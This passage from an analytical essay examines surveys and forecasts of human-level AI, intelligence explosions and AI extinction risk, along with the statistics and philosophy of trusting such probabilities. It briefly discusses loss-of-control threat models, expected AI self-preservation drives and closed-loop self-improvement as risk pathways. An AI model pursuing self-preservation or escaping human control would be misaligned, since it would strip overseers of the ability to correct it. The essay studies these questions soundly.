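Of the 170 responses behind the bottom row, which people usually quote, 115 came from participants in the first two rows' conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most-cited authors gave a median of 50% for machines far beyond humans within thirty years, compared with 75% in the bottom row, and less than half the overall probability of catastrophe. Their figures are imprecise too, because there were only 29 of them. No group expected a sudden jump, and the medians for machines far beyond humans within two years ranged from 5% to 15%.

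### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest series of surveys. It invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds, in which 17% and 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In that round, 10% of those invited responded, according to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

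AI Impacts sets a much higher bar for high-level machine intelligence than Müller and Bostrom did. Unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers ask only when this will be feasible, not when anyone will adopt it. They ask other respondents a similar question about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

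| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the 2023 survey, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, then averaged the curves. Every curve eventually approaches 100%, so none can represent the view that human-level AI may never come. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely, 4% of respondents answered "never", and 16.5% did so for 90%. Their averages exclude those answers.

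Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Their answers give an indirect forecast if progress continues at the same pace. An area that covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, would need another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for all tasks and far from the 93 years they gave for all occupations.

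### Two framing effects

In December 2024 the researchers' dates for when machines could do every task and every occupation were 56 years apart, though it is hard to see which occupation machines couldn't do if they could do every task. AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so differences between the people asked each question can't easily explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but the questions differed in more than one word. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents in 2023 had to do the same for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. These steps may have brought difficult cases to mind. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse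 survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement. Until someone finds the cause, quoting 2042 without 2098 leaves out half of the evidence.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents give a date or a probability. In 2023, half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the probability for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the task question, the chance reached 50% after 17 years in the first group's answers and after 34 years in the second's. On average, then, the first group thought human-level AI more likely than not within 20 years and the second thought it less likely than not, although both groups were asked for points on the same curve.

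The 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The change over time is still real, because AI Impacts used both versions in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined answer from 2022. The surveys are therefore better evidence about how opinion has changed than about the actual date.

### Would an explosion follow?

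AI Impacts also asks about an argument close to Good's. It runs that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within less than five years. Respondents say how likely they find this argument to be "broadly correct". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full spread of answers for 2016:

| Probability that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
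|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was "even chance", 41–60%. This isn't quite the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the argument claims only that feedback "could" speed up progress. Someone might accept it and still expect bottlenecks to prevent an explosion. On two more direct questions in 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty years. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

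Multiplying these medians can give the wrong chance of both events, because the chain rule applies to one person's probabilities and the medians may come from different people. A 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 10% chance of vastly better machines within two years of it multiply to 5%. Suppose half the respondents give 90% and 18% to the two claims, and the other half give 10% and 2%. The averages are 50% and 10%, with a product of 5%, but the average of each person's own product is 8.2%. Multiplying the group's figures gives too low an answer if people who expect human-level AI soon also expect it to improve quickly.

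Interviews show more of the researchers' reasoning. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects alone. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about when this automation would happen and how fast AI would then progress. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies.

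The interviewers found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of opinion in the field. They also defined an intelligence explosion as self-sustaining exponential growth in AI capabilities, a weaker claim than AI Impacts' tenfold speed-up because exponential growth doesn't require the percentage growth rate to rise.

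The split between companies and universities matters more. Company researchers see unpublished results, but they also have a financial and personal stake in believing that their work will succeed. The AI Impacts surveys can't show which effect is larger, because they probably include too few company researchers. Portfolio notes that frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

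### The extinction question

The most quoted number from these surveys comes from a question about how likely future progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the 1,321 researchers who received it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The question has no deadline. It also covers more than extinction, so an answer should include the chance that humanity survives under the permanent control of machines.

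In 2023, AI Impacts also tried other wordings on other respondents. One added a limit of a hundred years, and another asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* calls the result "robust" because every version had a median of 5% except the one about loss of control, which had a median of 10%. On that version, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. Loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have a lower probability. Like the forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman asked about Poland, the researchers seem to have found an outcome more likely when the question supplied a cause.

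In another version of the question, all respondents divided 100% among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, well below the 16.2% mean above, though the median was again 5%. Having to divide the total among five outcomes may have led people who would otherwise have given very high figures to give lower ones.

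A low response rate is a more serious worry. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that researchers who aren't concerned about AI may not have opened the survey. About half of the respondents in December 2024 gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%, but only about one in ten of those invited responded. In principle, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if no nonrespondents would have given such a high figure, to about 95%, if all of them would have.

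Neither extreme is believable, and Grace and her colleagues took steps against this bias. They paid participants and said little about the subject in the invitation. They also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so activists can't have dominated the sample. These checks can't detect a difference in opinion between respondents and otherwise similar people who didn't respond.

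Selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a slightly reworded version of the same question from people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer before the discussion was 50.5%. The new wording and the gap of more than two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but most of it surely comes from who chose to attend.

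Concern about AI also doesn't always mean wanting to slow it down. When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions, one about which pace would make researchers most optimistic and the other about what to do.

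### One set of answers, three averages

The 1,321 answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because the answers have a long upper tail, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. The median doesn't depend on how high the answers above it are, so it would still be 5% if they had all been 100%.

Five invented answers behave in much the same way: 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%. Froolow's simulation of Carlsmith's argument used another average, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, turn each probability p into odds, multiply the odds together and take the nth root, where n is the number of answers:

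combined odds = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

For the five answers, this gives odds of about 0.043, or a probability of 4.1%. The table shows what happens when one person changes their answer.

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five answers | 5% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| The most worried person says 90% instead of 60% | 5% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| The least worried person says 0.001% instead of 0.1% | 5% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
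| The least worried person says 0% | 5% | 16.2% | 0% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers, while the geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to low ones. A single answer of zero makes it zero, so anyone who uses it on the real survey, which contains zeros, must first replace them with small positive numbers. If 5% of the answers are zeros, replacing them with one in a million instead of one in a thousand lowers the combined odds by about 29%, although no respondent gave either figure.

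Each average suits a different purpose. The median describes a typical researcher. The mean is the right credence for someone who thinks one respondent has the correct probability but has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks each respondent has seen different evidence and wants to update consistently. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds double too, which isn't generally true of the mean. The mean seems the best starting point for deciding how much to worry, as it was for Froolow's simulation, but it gives a careless answer of 90% as much weight as a considered one.

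The 1,321 answers have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is 23 ÷ √1321, or about 0.6 points. The large sample therefore gives a precise estimate of what people like the respondents think, but their opinions could still be far from the truth.

The choice between median and mean also affects dates. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median estimate for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing was 2040, while the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers could only make the mean later.

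### What 241 language models answered

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked each of 241 AI models from 33 developers the extinction question, word for word, five times at every available reasoning setting. At default settings, the median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. In 88% of answers, the model selected loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

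Kauk thinks the figure is probably an average of what people have written, adjusted by the developers' training. Developers train the models on overlapping collections of text, including news stories about these polls, and then shape how the models respond to sensitive questions. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The figure's agreement with the latest survey should therefore not be counted as agreement from 241 more experts.

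Statistics gives a rough idea of how much such overlap matters. If n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, they are worth as much as this many independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, the models are equivalent to about 2 independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to fewer than 10. Kauk didn't estimate this correlation, and nobody can, because the errors are about an event that hasn't happened.

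Copying doesn't as easily explain his finding that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The figure rose from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. More capable models might judge the danger more accurately, or they might only have learned more of what people who worry about AI have written. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher, and longer reasoning barely changed the answers.

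### Why the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' estimates of P(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people who worked in machine learning or had published on it, and 111 responded.

Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Soares and Thorstad also disagreed most about Carlsmith's premises on how AI will behave.

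The two camps agree on some points. Although 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. Respondents could hold both views if they thought the risk was small but still worth some attention.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. He concludes that explaining the concepts is a good place to start. But the correlation doesn't show that knowledge causes worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most came from a single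 fellowship programme. The most worried respondents were, however, slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

### Forecasting specialists

Knowing how AI works is a different skill from assigning good probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a tournament in 2022 with 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, alongside experts on AI and other dangers. Grace and colleagues report the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

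| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5–10% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', though both groups answered the same question. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 5% from the AI Impacts survey, which had no deadline and included disempowerment. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within months or a few years. That experience teaches people not to overreact to news, but it may also make them too cautious when forecasting a technology with no precedent.

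Framing can also affect estimates of small probabilities. In a related experiment, members of the public gave estimates of AI extinction risk that differed almost a millionfold depending on the format. Their estimates were much lower after they saw examples of the odds of other rare events. Grace and her co-authors think AI researchers may be less susceptible because they know the subject and are used to numbers.

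The institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. A commenter who checked the full report argued that this summary misreported the answers, so the figure may be unreliable.

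Questions with a clear measurement are easier to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, the panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April.

| | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
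| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

These medians imply a sharp slowdown. The experts expected the horizon to more than double in about eight months, then to take at least three years to do so again. METR estimates that 50% horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the horizon in the survey would grow from 1.5 to 8 hours by about March 2027. METR also added Claude Mythos Preview to its results before the survey closed, and Ramez Naam puts that model's horizon at about four hours, already above all three forecasts for the end of the year. The panel may still have had good reasons to expect slower growth, such as limits on computing power.

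Forecasts about feedback in AI research vary just as widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different things, since an AI system might build its successor no faster than people would. Someone who accepts both Clark's 60% and the survey's 8% must think that automating AI research usually won't speed up progress much at first.

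Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who chooses to submit them. Its median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The site scores forecasters once the outcome is known, which rewards care on short-term questions. It can't yet reward anyone for being right about human-level AI, and a forecaster who expects the scores to stop mattering after a singularity has little incentive to forecast one accurately.

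### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong, which is a reason to look at prices as well as opinions. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates, after inflation, should reveal whether markets expect transformative AI. Their argument starts from a standard equation:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × expected growth in consumption

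θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If people expect to be vastly richer in twenty years, they have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher rates. If they expect to be dead, they have little reason to save either. Both a wonderful singularity and a fatal one should therefore raise rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real rates do tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. Since long-term rates were low, they concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within the next few decades.

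A simple calculation shows how much this can rule out. Suppose there is a probability p that, within thirty years, either everyone is dead or people are so rich that the money from a bond is worth almost nothing to them. If the bond otherwise keeps its ordinary value, that possibility raises the thirty-year rate by:

−ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

| Probability within 30 years | Increase in the yearly interest rate |
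|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors as a whole weren't nearly certain of a singularity, but poor evidence against their giving it a 10% or 20% chance, because government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks can easily move rates by half a percentage point.

Interest rates may also fail to reflect what the best-informed people think. Someone who expects extinction can borrow and spend now, but gets no later reward for being right. Fear can also lower rates, because people who expect AI to take their jobs without making them rich may save more.

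The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later examined how bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that investors lowered their growth expectations or gave less probability to extreme outcomes, including extinction and extraordinary abundance. Someone who believed a singularity was imminent would predict the opposite. But the number of releases was small, and other news also moved bond prices in the weeks that followed.

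### How good have the forecasts been?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the mid-twentieth century. More than a third of the predictions, regardless of when they were made, placed it 15 to 25 years in the future, and experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts. Müller and Bostrom mention this work when introducing their own survey, in which the median estimate in 2012 and 2013 was a little under thirty years away.

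The collection shows that published predictions deserve little trust, but people who publish a date often have something exciting to announce. Polls of whole groups give different results. In 1972, 17% of the answers from a group of 67 British and American computer scientists put human-level computing twenty years away, 19% fifty years away and 25% more than fifty. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of those who voted said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

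In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for human-level performance on all tasks fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. It fell by 27 years in only eight. This could happen if researchers had been too slow to recognise progress, but also if they were getting carried away by ChatGPT and its successors.

Recent forecasts of AI progress that we can already check have mostly been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert on the standing panel predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of the problems in a difficult programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute's earlier work also found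 that forecasts tended to underestimate benchmark progress. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems. If even a few of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 turn out to be correct, the theorems have come far sooner than those respondents expected.

A forecaster should probably correct for this by expecting faster progress on tests than the panels predict. It is harder to justify making the date of human-level AI earlier by the same amount, because the experts may have underestimated how quickly developers could train models to pass tests but been right about how long it takes to replace a worker. METR also found that models were weaker where success depends on judgement. When predicting an intelligence explosion, forecasters should apply most of the correction if they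 think it needs only skills that developers can test, and much less if they think it needs good research taste.

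## Whether the numbers can be trusted or acted on

Most of the critics so far have objected to a particular forecast or its inputs. Others object to putting probabilities on these events at all. They say the numbers have no proper basis, or that when the stakes are vast, even a silly number can justify drastic action.

### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a probability should not be acted on without evidence for it. In their example, two people announce an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, and nobody would act on this without asking for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right, and think that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

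An inductive estimate relies on past cases. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on the comparison group, which is good enough for insurance. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or lose control of it.

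A deductive estimate relies on a model of how something works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact must be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk has no comparable theory, because it depends on future technology and on how people govern it.

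That leaves people's subjective estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at no more than a hundredth of that, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as research, but they do object to governments using them to justify restrictions. This is partly a political objection, because they think a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models owes the people who lose by it more of an explanation than an expert estimate of 10%.

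An estimate can also go unexplained because the evidence behind it is secret. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work relies on evidence that Anthropic redacted. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was preparing to sell shares to the public in the same month, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. This gives outsiders good reason to want the missing evidence, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

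The criticism is strongest for the last of the five claims, that the outcome is catastrophic. Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone draw on data, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts can be useful, but they warn that a milestone defined precisely enough to score may not mean much. They agreed with Metaculus's 96% forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

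Narayanan and Kapoor still list the 2024 essay as foundational, but since then they have mostly written about what they expect instead of superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. In an interview with Mounk, Narayanan called existential threats a valid concern but said that bottlenecks would spread AI's effects over decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including slow adoption and "speed limits" on AI progress.

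In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI improving itself. When Anthropic published a chart of how much research Claude leads, he replied that delegating tasks to AI is several steps short of an intelligence explosion. But he called a fully closed loop of self-improvement a better target for regulation than thresholds for computing power.

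In 2024, he and Kapoor had told governments to reject restrictions on AI development. Regulating one process is a narrower proposal. People can support it without agreeing on a probability of extinction, but they still have to judge that a closed loop is dangerous enough to justify regulating it.

### Probabilities that nobody writes down

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government has to choose a policy, and any policy makes sense only for some probabilities. Price (2023) says in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

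Suppose a safety measure costs £10 billion and would halve the probability, p, of a catastrophe that does £100 trillion of damage. On cost alone, it is worth buying if:

p × ½ × £100 trillion > £10 billion

This is true if p is above 0.02%, a threshold that rises with the cost of the measure. A government that rejects the measure because nobody knows p is acting as if p were below the threshold, unless it doubts that the measure works or has some other objection.

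| Cost of halving the risk | Worth paying if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| £10 billion | 0.02% |
| £1 trillion | 2% |
| £10 trillion | 20% |

The superforecasters' median of 0.38% would justify only the first measure, while the AI experts' median of 3% would justify the first two. The forecasts differ by a factor of about eight but lead to the same decision on two of the three measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible". A commenter on their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. The commenter also noted that the essay says restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If the probabilities are too unreliable to support restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident in that prediction either.

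Another commenter raised a problem for both sides. People can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one, but AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Someone who gives catastrophe a 2% probability may think that AI is fairly safe, or that it is very dangerous but people will respond well. These two views support different policies. The calculation above requires an estimate of how much a measure would change the risk, which p(doom) alone doesn't provide.

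The reply shows that doing nothing isn't neutral, but it doesn't make any particular number better founded. It also doesn't answer the political objection, since a government may have no right to impose a policy that passes a cost-benefit test.

### From near questions to distant ones

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record can make up for reasoning that is hard to assess behind a forecast. Being excellent at predicting elections, for example, doesn't show that someone is skilled at predicting alien landings.

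They also argue that scores can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, for the first forecaster to be 95% likely to have the better score.

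That conclusion is too pessimistic, because most of the difficulty comes from giving the forecasters different events, so that luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those concern events with a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the forecaster's figures were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

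The main obstacle is that nobody can find 300 events that resemble an AI catastrophe. Some of a good forecaster's habits, such as looking for base rates and checking that probabilities are consistent, should help with any question. Knowledge of one subject helps much less with another, and forecasters get little practice at questions that take decades to settle. Superforecasters have a mixed record even on AI questions that are settled sooner.

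Scores on near-term questions can still help to choose between two views of AI if the views make different predictions. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI milestone a 60% chance of being reached in 2027 and another gives it 5%. If it is reached, the odds that the first forecaster has the better view of AI progress go up twelvefold. This is a reason to trust the first forecaster's predictions of when other milestones will be reached, but a much weaker reason to trust their probability of catastrophe, which also depends on whether people can control advanced AI.

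The two best-known camps have often agreed about the near future. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) expected existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028 and AI systems to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029. If both predictions come true, the results won't favor either camp. The AI Futures Project has more recently forecast that AI will probably surpass the best human researchers in 2027, which is a much better test because the normal-technology camp doesn't expect it.

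### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the possibility that it isn't, using the same kind of formula as the one for Roodman's growth curve:

P(X) = P(X | model right) × P(model right) + P(X | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

In their example, a careful report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose you think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance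 that the argument is flawed.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often published arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, though these were mostly errors in rounding and copying.

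Very small estimates can therefore be close to meaningless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one in a million chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times as high. NASA's managers made a less extreme mistake before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, when they aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch while, according to Price, the engineers' estimate was about one in 100.

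The formula has the opposite effect on very high estimates. The table applies it to four probabilities of an AI catastrophe, assuming a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is.

| Risk if the argument is right | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| One in five million (Thorstad on Carlsmith's premises) | 0.5% |
| 5% (Carlsmith's original product) | 5% |
| 77% (the least that Soares's review implies) | 70% |
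| 99% | 90% |

The lowest estimate rises 25,000-fold. The highest falls by only a tenth, but that raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to 10%, which would matter a lot to anyone deciding whether to try to prevent one. Carlsmith's figure doesn't change, because it equals the risk assumed if the argument is wrong.

The correction only suits a probability that leaves out the chance of error. If Thorstad's or Soares's probabilities already include doubts about their own reasoning, the correction counts those doubts twice. A simulation's output nearly always leaves out such doubts. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback in AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, then adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next". A probability based on his calculation should also include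 the chance that he is wrong.

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of error in three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. AI forecasts can fail in all three. The growth equation borrowed from economics may not suit a workforce that grows very quickly, a single r may be too crude, and METR found a mistake in its own curve fitting. If someone gives the three parts a 90%, 80% and 95% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 68% chance of being sound.

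A second argument for the same conclusion reduces doubt only if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong have a 1% chance of both being wrong. If both extrapolate METR's time horizons, an error in those measurements could invalidate both.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can give the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so the final answer is always a guess. This is true, but we can calculate how much the guess matters. If you are 90% confident in a 99% risk estimate and have no idea what the risk is if the estimate is wrong, the overall risk is between 89.1% and 99.1%. With the same confidence in the one in five million estimate, it is between almost zero and 10%.

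### A range instead of a number

Someone in that position could report the whole range. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The argument for it is that the evidence about AI doesn't justify a single number. A person who says 7% usually can't explain why they didn't say 4%, so the precision is false. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about scoring rules, which treat a forecaster's belief as a single probability when it is more likely to be a wide range.

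They also suspect that scoring pushes people towards the top of their range. A standard scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. It also rewards forecasters for reporting the average of their range, which may be well above what they would call their real opinion. But the average is the right figure for making decisions, as with Froolow's simulation, so reporting it isn't a bias.

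A range of probabilities can leave a decision unsettled. In the earlier example, a person whose credence runs from 0.5% to 10% should pay £10 billion to halve the risk but should not pay £10 trillion. The threshold for paying £1 trillion is 2%, which falls inside their range, so the decision depends on how they use the range. They could act on the worst case and pay, or refuse because paying isn't justified at every probability in the range. They could also take an average, but that replaces the range with a single number.

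People who use a range of probabilities can also turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose one ticket pays a pound if there is a singularity by 2100, another pays a pound if there isn't, and each costs 40 pence. Buying both guarantees a profit of 20 pence. Anyone with a single credence will want at least one of them. Someone whose range is 20% to 80%, and who buys a ticket only if it is a good deal across the whole range, will refuse each ticket when it is offered separately.

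New evidence can widen a range of probabilities. If someone puts the chance of a catastrophe between 0.1% and 20%, and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, their new range is about 1% to 71%. That range is much wider in percentage points, although the ratio of top to bottom is smaller.

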